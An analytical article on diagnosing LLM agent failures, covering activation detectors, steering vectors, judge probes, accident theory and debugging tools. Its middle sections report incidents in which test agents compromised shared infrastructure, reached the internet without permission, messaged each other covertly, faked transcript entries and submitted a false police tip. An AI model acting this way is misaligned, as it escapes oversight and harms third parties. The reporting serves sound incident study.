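| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
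| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

The judge, a Mistral model that was given each transcript without examples, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. The probabilities behind its verdicts also ranked the runs no better than chance. A judge can misclassify a run from its transcript because an agent can end a successful run and an abandoned one with the same polite message.

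Some of the activation detector's advantage comes from simpler clues, such as transcript length. Its AUROC fell to 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for length. On runs without a tool error, where operators most need help, the AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Most alerts would also be false in a system that rarely fails. If 5% of runs fail and the detector is set to flag 10% of the successful ones, a quarter of its alerts are for runs that failed. If 1% of runs fail, that share drops to 6%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first.

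A high score doesn't explain what caused it, because it combines thousands of differences into one number. In the refund run, step 3 might get the same high score whether A is about to rely on an outdated document or the customer wrote in an unusual style. Naagarajan and Streif tried to break the activations down into simpler components that might each have a meaning, but found almost none that were active in failures but not in successes. On one set of runs, the best single component had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for all the activations together. They say they don't know what the signal represents.

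In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using the made-up order number #W0000000. The wording of the request looked normal, but the activations were highly unusual. The score was useful for finding the run, but a person still had to read the tool call to see what was wrong with it.

### Changing activations to test a cause

An unusual activation may be a side effect that doesn't affect the decision. To test whether it matters, researchers change it while the model is running. One method is activation patching, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines as running the model on two different prompts and copying one component's output from one run into the other. If the decision changes, that component carries information that affects it.

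Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied an agent's choice between calling a tool and replying in text. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model, Qwen3-8B, called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. Copying the activations at one position in layer 24 from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call every time. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs. Adding this average, which they call the tool-call vector, turned every text reply in 200 new pairs into a tool call, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

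The test included only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so these perfect scores are weak evidence of how the method performs in ordinary use. A harder test used customer-service runs with long histories and 16 to 43 tools. Adding the same vector turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect did not come from merely disturbing the model.

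This is good evidence that the vector influences a real decision by an agent. Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt showing the model how to format a tool call creates a strong tendency to make one, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress this tendency. A developer whose agent keeps making unnecessary calls could start by looking at the format instructions. But the vector doesn't show whether a call is a good idea. In the refund run, it might make A search again, but the developer still wouldn't know why A chose the outdated policy. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to repairing mistakes. It reports that shifting activations made two small models call tools they had wrongly left unused, and skip calls they didn't need, on arithmetic and factual questions.

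Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied these methods to a naturally occurring failure. A web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B received a list of the possible actions on each page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

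Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict these invented actions. It had an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written any tokens. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, that would mean about 277 corrected and 47 spoiled. An action counts as invented if it isn't on the list, so a corrected action is possible on the page but may still be wrong.

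Although the intervention worked, Aghzal and colleagues consider it only a partial explanation. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction seems to depend on both the format and the failure. They also couldn't trace the failure to specific components of the model, since adjusting the most promising ones corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. They couldn't identify one responsible input either. Disrupting the list of actions changed some valid decisions, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history.

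Fair comparisons are also hard to find for agents. Patching works best on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the verb in Gong and colleagues' prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the results depend on the choice of prompts, components and measure. In real web tasks, a failed step and a successful one usually involve different pages, goals and histories. When Aghzal and colleagues created pairs by deleting the valid action from the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged too much to be compared.

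### What judges encode but don't report

The same tools can be applied to the judges that read logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges name the wrong step because they lack the necessary information or because they fail to use it. The researchers gave failed runs from Who&When to seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They then trained probes to pick out the labelled step from the model's activations at the end of each step.

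The probes found the responsible step far more often than the models did when asked. The table shows step accuracy for four of the seven models, using the best of three ways of asking them.

| Model | Captain-Agent: asked | Probe | Graft | Magentic-One: asked | Probe | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
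| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and try to close it with a method they call grafting, which uses attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text a model draws on. Some heads tend to focus on the labelled step while the model prepares its answer, and others strongly influence which step number it writes. Grafting takes a vote among up to five heads of the first kind, then adjusts heads of the second kind to make the model more likely to write the winning number. Grafting did better than asking the model in every case in the table, but usually worse than the probe.

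The experiment doesn't fully justify the name of the gap. The probe was trained on labelled runs, while the model answered without seeing any, so part of the probe's advantage may come from learning how people label this collection. The probe may also have learned where in a run the labelled step tends to fall, since activations can encode position. Zheng and colleagues don't compare their results with a positional rule. On the complete collection, the best such rules reach only 16% and 12%, too low to explain the whole result. The test sets are small, however. The percentages are consistent with 63 Captain-Agent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so a single Magentic-One run would change the result by 3.6 points.

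Grafting is better evidence that the information is in the model, because it relies on where the model's own attention heads focus. But Zheng and colleagues used the labels to choose those heads, and the method then pushes the model towards the answer the heads selected. It therefore doesn't show that the model would have used the information on its own.

When Zheng and colleagues asked larger models directly, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the Captain-Agent runs and Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the Magentic-One runs. Both results were better than those of any probe or graft on the small models. A developer who can send her logs to a hosted model would do better to ask one of these larger models. Grafting could be useful if the logs are confidential and she has to diagnose them with a small model on her own computer. She would still need labelled failures to choose the heads, and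 she would get a step number without a reason.

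## Causes that lie outside the run

The methods described so far look for the cause of a failure in the agent's steps, its inputs or the model's internal computations. In the refund run, though, somebody at the shop had left an old policy where a search would list it first, and somebody had designed a review in which B could approve a proposal without opening any policy. Neither appears in the log, because both happened before the run began.

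### Several conditions at once

People who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry expect to find causes of this kind. In *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots or nurses. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers have built into the system, and they may do no harm for years until they combine with an active failure. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for an accident to happen. In the refund run, the active failures were A's choice of document and B's approval. The latent conditions included the old policy in the index and a review that required no evidence.

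Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, drew a stronger conclusion in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Complex systems have so many defences that a disaster usually takes several small faults together. Cook therefore considered it fundamentally wrong to name one "root cause", and thought people do so because they need something specific to blame. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed, if nothing enforces the rule that would keep the whole system safe. At the shop, the rule is that no refund may exceed the amount in the current policy.

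An investigator can also always ask "why" once more. A opened the old policy because it came first in the results, and it came first because nobody had deleted it when the new one appeared. Suppose nobody deleted it because one department writes the policies, another maintains the index, and neither is responsible for deleting old versions. The investigator could then ask why no manager had noticed. On the systems view, the root cause is just the point where the investigator stopped asking. Sidney Dekker, who writes about human error, says that investigators construct causes rather than find them.

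B's approval raises similar questions. B may have had no tool for opening policies, or its prompt may have told it to keep the queue short. The harness may also have accepted a bare "yes". The next table shows how the place where an investigator stops affects what the shop changes:

| Cause named | Change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A opened an outdated policy | Tell A to check dates | A ignores the instruction, or the document has no date |
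| The old policy was in the index | Delete it | The next policy change leaves another one behind |
| Nobody had the job of deleting old policies | Delete the old version automatically when a new one appears | A misreads the current policy |
| B could approve without looking | Make the software compare each amount with the current policy | The policy itself is wrong |

A developer fixing a failure needs a definite target because she has to edit a particular prompt, document or program. This is the practical case for naming a single decisive step, and it is a good objection to an investigation that ends with a list of contributing factors. Under the systems view, she can still choose a target, but it isn't the one true cause, and it may lie outside the agents' steps.

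She can also test these wider causes by replay. For example, she could delete the old policy from her copy of the shop's systems, leave both agents unchanged and rerun the failed refunds. As a placebo, she would also rerun them with the old policy still in place.

Latent conditions are hard to discover from logs, however, because they are often the same in every run. In the earlier example of 50 refunds, ten of which went wrong, B could have approved all 50 without looking. Comparing the failed runs with the successful ones would then not reveal the design of the review as a cause.

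Hindsight also makes failed runs hard to judge. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about past events and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than those who didn't, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who labels a failed run is in the same position. B's approval looks careless to a reader who knows that €40 was wrong, but B may have approved hundreds of correct refunds in the same way. The developer could check by mixing failed and successful runs, hiding the outcomes and asking reviewers which steps look wrong. If they object to B's approval equally often in both groups, the problem is a permanent weakness in the shop's review rather than one bad decision by B.

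### Faults in the system around the model

Several studies have looked for the causes of agent failures in the design of the system. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of multi-agent system failures into 14 types. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's specification, breakdowns between agents, and missing or inadequate checks of the result. B's approval would belong in the last group.

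Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, whose agents play employees of a software company, but kept the same language model. Better instructions about the agents' roles raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Reorganising the work so that it continued until a reviewing agent approved the result raised the rate by 15.6 points. A developer can therefore prevent some failures without changing the model. But the original design didn't necessarily cause those failures, since a good design can make up for a weak model.

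*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) studied the code around the model more directly. The researchers classified the bugs described in 1,268 posts and code snippets about agents from Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Logic bugs, such as a missing condition or an unsuitable function, were the most common, at 22.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Conflicting or missing software libraries caused another 13% to 14%. "Model bugs", which arise when a developer asks a model for something it can't do, made up only 5.9% on Stack Overflow and 2.3% on GitHub.

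These figures don't measure what share of failed runs comes from faulty code, because developers ask for help with problems they notice. Nobody at the shop would post a question about the €40 refund, for example, because nothing crashed. Among the Stack Overflow bugs, 60.6% made the program crash and only 1.6% were silent failures. The false reports of success in Advani's customer-service runs suggest that silent failures are common in practice.

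A bug's symptoms can still help a developer find it. Islam and colleagues traced the bug to the planning component in two-thirds of cases where an agent repeated itself endlessly, and to the memory component in about half of cases where an agent lost the earlier conversation. Both symptoms were rare, with roughly nine and fifteen reports on Stack Overflow respectively, so these shares are only a rough guide.

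Islam and colleagues also built an agent to label the bugs automatically. On the Hugging Face posts, it matched 39.4% of a human annotator's labels when given only the question and 59.3% when also given the replies, including those the annotator had marked as solutions.

### Failures that the grader got wrong

Sometimes the fault lies in the test that marked the run as a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

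| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Grader rejected a valid result | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one WebArena run, the grader rejected the agent's correct list of five book recommendations. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, agents searching for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a test meant to block bots.

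The overall rate depends on the mix of benchmarks, since WorkArena had no wrong verdicts and two others had more than 20%. Dong and colleagues also sampled only failures, so they can't estimate how often graders accept a bad result. These errors matter for attribution because a judge asked which step caused the failure will usually name one, even if the agent did everything right. Checking the verdict first takes comparatively little effort. Dong and colleagues did this before classifying anything, and assigned causes only to the 122 failures they considered genuine.

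### Two investigations of one incident

An impossible task may also change how an agent behaves. Investigators named this as one of the causes of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared the same day.

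OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which resembles how Reason and Cook describe accidents. Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In some training tasks, the expected tools didn't work and models received a reward for getting around the restrictions. The security causes OpenAI named were previously unknown flaws in a shared service from which the agents downloaded software, and indirect routes to the internet.

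METR agreed about the impossible tasks and the shared service but disagreed about the agents' aim. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to METR, they seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic grader worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If METR is right, a false belief about the grader helped cause the attack, and removing the solutions from the internet wouldn't have been enough to prevent it. However, METR's account relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them.

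| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Causes named | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, rewards in training, security flaws | Impossible tasks, a service that let the agents find one another, beliefs about the grader |
| Main evidence | Millions of training and test runs, and experiments after the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
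| Outside its scope | How OpenAI responds to alignment incidents, under separate review | Origins in training, effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's response and remedies |

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This association is strong, but the unsolved tasks may also have kept agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Separating these explanations would require repeating the test without the unsolved tasks and with equal limits on reasoning.

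OpenAI's evidence about training is also correlational. Its researchers reviewed the models' reasoning from one of the training runs and found that attempts to probe the environment became more common as training went on. This would be expected if the rewards had taught the behaviour, but training the model again without those rewards would be a firmer test.

After the incident, OpenAI changed the setup around the models and measured how often they tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's public products, which suggests that the setup made a large difference. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI changed the harness and instructions together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

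METR could not re-run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, so its investigators had to work from records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The records were also missing a little of the agents' activity. Because the transcripts were so long, METR had other AI agents read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. They sometimes made things up, overlooked large amounts of data or sided uncritically with the agent they were reading about. METR expects that some of their errors remain.

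### What the investigators were asked to find

Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, and two colleagues summed up a principle of accident investigation in the title of a 2009 paper, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. METR's assignment is an example. METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR concluded that it had. The questions omitted three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, including how the behaviour arose in training. Someone who read only METR's findings could easily conclude that the benchmark was at fault and training wasn't, but METR never examined the training.

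The limits on dates had a similar effect. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, but the first improvised messages between agents date from May. METR disclosed all these restrictions. It also disclosed that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. OpenAI reported on the training and the events in May, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

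According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full root cause analysis should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but its researchers had six days at OpenAI.

### The warnings before the incident

The weeks before the break-in show why it matters where an investigation stops. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the shared service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut down the affected copy, blocked the flaws it had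 found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents were again using the service to exchange messages, by a different method.

OpenAI had repaired the causes it knew about, but the test still contained impossible tasks and persistent models, and the agents still shared a service. This is a single case, but it matches what the systems view predicts when a repair removes one condition and leaves the others. After the break-in, OpenAI removed that service from the test environment, so it did eventually need a specific target.

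Axios reported these early signals under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Such signals are harder to recognize during a test of hacking ability, where suspicious network activity is less surprising than elsewhere. A fair judgment of the June 27 decision would require knowing what the staff on call had seen and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

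Their decision had its own causes. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, even though another team had seen it in May. Calling the decision a mistake by the on-call staff would not fix that gap between teams. OpenAI's remedies include a central process for responding to incidents and a tool for stopping tests quickly.

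### When companies blame the test

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, this involved six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Anthropic explained that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

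The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that Anthropic presented these events mainly as failures of the test setup and its supervision, rather than of the model's alignment. There is a good case for this view, because the models could not have reached any real organisation without the misconfiguration. They had also received false information about where they were, whereas METR found that many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

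But the misconfiguration can be necessary for the harm without fully explaining it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Unauthorised actions could therefore occur without the configuration error. Because the tasks differed, the comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed to the earlier incidents. TechSpot reports that Anthropic later described its incidents as a "failure of operational security" and said that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

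A further review found problems outside cybersecurity tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip, which the police department's system flagged as spam. One could blame the model for inventing a witness statement, or the test designers for letting it fill in real forms. The remedies Engadget lists mostly change the model's surroundings. Anthropic stopped using some tests, moved others offline, restricted what its web tools can do and built software to block such actions. These changes can prevent a false tip even if nobody finds out why the model wrote it.

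### What the law requires a report to say

Companies that investigate their own incidents can largely choose how far back to look, unless a regulator requires more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out how they can comply. Under the Code, a company reports the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident and provides a root cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the company's safeguards.

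This wording allows for causes outside the run. In the refund case, it would cover the outdated policy as an input and B's review as a failed safeguard. It is less clear whether it would cover the fact that nobody had the job of deleting old policies. The Code also doesn't prescribe a method or a definition of a root cause, so a company could base its analysis on one reading of a log or on hundreds of replays.

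California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires much less. When a developer of a frontier model reports a critical safety incident to the state, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without saying what caused the incident.

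## Presenting a diagnosis to the people who must act on it

A diagnosis can be correct and still be useless to an operator who has no time to read it, can't follow it or can't tell it from a wrong one. If the developer at the shop opens the complete record of the refund run, the cause is in front of her, but so are thousands of words of prompts and tool results. A presentation is ergonomic if it fits the operator's task, time and knowledge. Researchers measure this in several ways:

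- **Time:** how long the operator takes to reach a conclusion.
- **Correct diagnoses:** how often that conclusion is right.
- **Correct repairs:** how often the operator's change fixes the agent.
- **Workload:** how demanding the work feels. Most studies use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.
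- **Appropriate reliance:** whether the operator accepts the tool's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

These measures can disagree. People may finish sooner because they have stopped checking, and a low workload score shows only how the work felt.

### What different operators need

A developer usually has many runs, access to the code and time to experiment. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who described reading 50 to 100 or more long messages for a single task. To test a change, they had to restart the whole run, and the original error might not recur. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. These developers typically began with an overview of the run, then looked for failures, then worked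 out what each failure meant in context, because a later action may make up for an earlier failure.

Some of the people who improve agents are not programmers. For *XAGEN* (2025), Wang, Koh and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, two of whom were specialists in other fields with little knowledge of AI. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer would need a week to install and learn the existing tools. Yet some outputs need a specialist's judgement. At the shop, the person who writes the refund policies would recognise the outdated one immediately, but might not be able to find it in a log of tool calls.

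Someone supervising agents as they run has much less time. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes an extreme case, a submarine sailor who watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand networked devices while also tracking ships and planning weapons use. A supervisor of the refund agents needs to know, before step 6, that the amount looks wrong and why, and needs a button that holds the payment.

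An incident investigator may have weeks to work, but often has only one incident and no chance to repeat it. Others will also dispute the findings, so the investigator needs to link every claim to the original record and know which records are missing.

The interface studies below mostly involved developers, researchers and students examining finished runs. None tested supervisors under time pressure or people investigating a real incident.

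### Editing a run and stepping through it

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer run a counterfactual replay by hand. It lists the messages the agents exchanged and saves the agents' state before each one. The developer can rewrite an earlier message and let the agents continue from there. The new run appears in a column beside the original, so the developer can compare the two.

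AGDebugger restores an agent's state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page address and scroll position, but not the state of programs on the page or on the remote server. That is probably good enough for exploring an idea, but a developer who wants to measure a causal repair would need a more exact copy.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed runs of Magentic-One, with two separate groups. The six people in one group diagnosed one run with the full version and the other with a reduced version that had no resets and no overview of the different attempts. They had 15 minutes per run, and with the full version they read for about ten minutes before editing anything. Five of the six preferred the full version, but they described the errors equally well with both.

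The other group was eight people who already had a list of the errors. Each had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. They gave the reset feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have succeeded by restarting the run or editing its prompts in the usual way.

The participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. For example, one participant told the browsing agent to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading off the first row. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Many participants couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference or the agents had just behaved differently by chance. AGDebugger also lets a user restart from a message without changing it, which provides a comparison for the edited run, but the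 user has to repeat both the edited and unedited versions and count the results.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts conventional code debuggers for AI agents. A developer can set breakpoints, which pause the agent before or after it calls the model or a tool, and can edit the prompt or tool call before continuing. The display shows the agent's exchange with the model in one column and its exchange with the tools in another, and a language model summarizes each message in one sentence. AgentStepper also records how the agent's code files change after each tool call. Connecting it to three existing coding agents required changing about 40 lines of code for each.

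Hutter and Pradel divided 12 computer science students and PhD candidates into two groups. One used AgentStepper, and the other read the raw logs in a code editor. In a comprehension task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run. The scores barely differed, at 64% with the logs and 67% with AgentStepper. (The paper's abstract calls these means, while its results section calls them medians.)

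The difference was larger when participants had to find two bugs in the program around the model, with 12 minutes for each. The group with raw logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts. The AgentStepper group succeeded in 6 of 10, after Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs.

In one of the bugs, the agent's tool reported that it had changed the code, but the file stayed the same. AgentStepper showed the file before and after the call, so a user could see the contradiction without working it out from the log. This may be why the display helped. The study provides useful evidence about showing what an agent actually changed, but less about breakpoints, because participants examined recorded runs.

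Hutter and Pradel report that the advantage was statistically significant for both bugs, but the samples are too small for much confidence. For each bug, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five succeeded with AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

### Summaries, flowcharts and comparisons

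DiLLS organises a run into three layers. The top layer shows the agents' plans and whether each planned action succeeded. The middle layer shows the operations that made up each action, and the bottom layer is the original log. In the refund run, a user might start with "pay the correct refund", open the step in which A looked up the policy, and then read the search results.

Sheng and colleagues gave 12 developers 20 minutes each to diagnose two failed Magentic-One runs, one with DiLLS and the other with a chronological log. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They also had a lower workload with DiLLS, and their confidence was 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42 with the log.

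However, Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so some of the additional failures may not have been failures. Participants agreed with each other more often when using DiLLS. Of the failures reported with DiLLS, 58% were identified by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% of those reported with the log. That agreement may reflect accuracy, but a misleading summary could also lead three people to the same wrong conclusion. Participants suggested fixes but did not try them.

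XAgen is for people with less technical knowledge. It turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language-model judge scores each task's output and explains its score, and the user can add comments that the judge takes into account later. The user can also edit the agents' instructions and rerun the agents.

Eight people with varying experience of AI each worked on improving two systems, one for web design and one for academic writing. They used XAgen for one system, and raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked its flowchart best. The study did not measure whether they found the right errors or improved the output. One participant called the judge's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own", and some copied the judge's explanations into the agents'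 instructions. If the judge's diagnosis is wrong, copying it could make the mistake permanent.

AgentGUI displays running agents as workers at desks in a small cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens the agent's timeline, files and commands, and the user can send the agent new instructions. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same kind of agent. Eight people used both to answer questions about finished runs, such as how long the agent spent on something or what files it produced.

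They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The questions had known answers, so the result is more reliable than a rating. But they tested whether people could look up facts, and the quiz told them where to look. A developer could find when A opened the policy, for example, without realising that it was the wrong policy.

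The tools above mostly display one run at a time, but *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated runs of the same task. It divides the task into "information nodes", which are pieces of information the agents must obtain, however they do it. For the refund task, these might be the customer's order, the current policy and the correct amount. A language model suggests the nodes and judges whether each run reached them, and the developer can correct the suggestions.

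In one example, a developer used InconLens to examine five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None completed the task. Some kept searching the same websites for prices until a human-verification check blocked them, while others wrote a program to fetch the data and got further. The developer concluded that the orchestrator should change its approach sooner when a search stalls. This hypothesis is plausible and would have been hard to form from one log, but nobody tested the change. The developer had also helped to design InconLens. Five other experts tried the tool and reported low workload, but there was no other tool for comparison.

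A developer with hundreds of different failures needs another kind of summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to a manual method: read at least 100 logs, note the earliest failure in each, group these into five to ten themes, and start with the most common. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar process for language models' answers. A judge model criticises each answer, and the software groups the criticisms into recurring issues and counts them. In one set of mathematics problems, it found calculation errors in 13.2% of answers. The user can click on an issue to see the answers behind it.

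Twelve AI practitioners and researchers rated CLEAR at 4.25 out of 5 for saving time, but only 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the issues it reported vague or couldn't tell which were serious, and they asked for severity labels. The most frequent problem may not be the most important, since one payment to the wrong person matters more than ten refund emails with spelling mistakes.

### How strong the evidence is

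| Tool | Participants | Compared with | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | 6 | Reduced version | Described errors | Equally good descriptions |
| AGDebugger | 8 | Nothing | Steered a failed run | 2 of 8 reached the right answer |
| AgentStepper | 12, in two groups | Raw logs | Answered questions and found bugs | Comprehension 67% v 64%; bugs found 6 of 10 v 2 of 12 |
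| DiLLS | 12 | Chronological log | Listed failures | 3.67 v 2.25 failures reported |
| XAgen | 8 | Raw logs and AgentOps | Improved two systems | Higher ratings |
| InconLens | 5 | Nothing | Compared repeated runs | Low reported workload |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Hermes Dashboard | Looked up facts | 90 v 145 seconds; accuracy 93% v 80% |

The studies consistently found that people prefer a structured display to a raw log, which is plausible given the logs' length. They provide much less evidence on whether people diagnose failures better. Only AgentStepper's study checked diagnoses against known bugs and compared two groups. None of the studies compared the number of successful repairs with and without the tool. Each tool's developers also ran its study, often with colleagues or students, and participants may have judged the new design generously.

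Research on ordinary software gives further reason for caution. *TrajAudit* (2026), which presents an automatic diagnosis tool for coding agents, cites a study by Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso, *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). They gave student programmers a list of lines of code, ranked by how suspicious each looked in a spectrum analysis. The list helped the stronger programmers find an easy fault faster but gave no clear advantage on a harder one. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made little difference. Many participants looked at the faulty line without recognising the fault.

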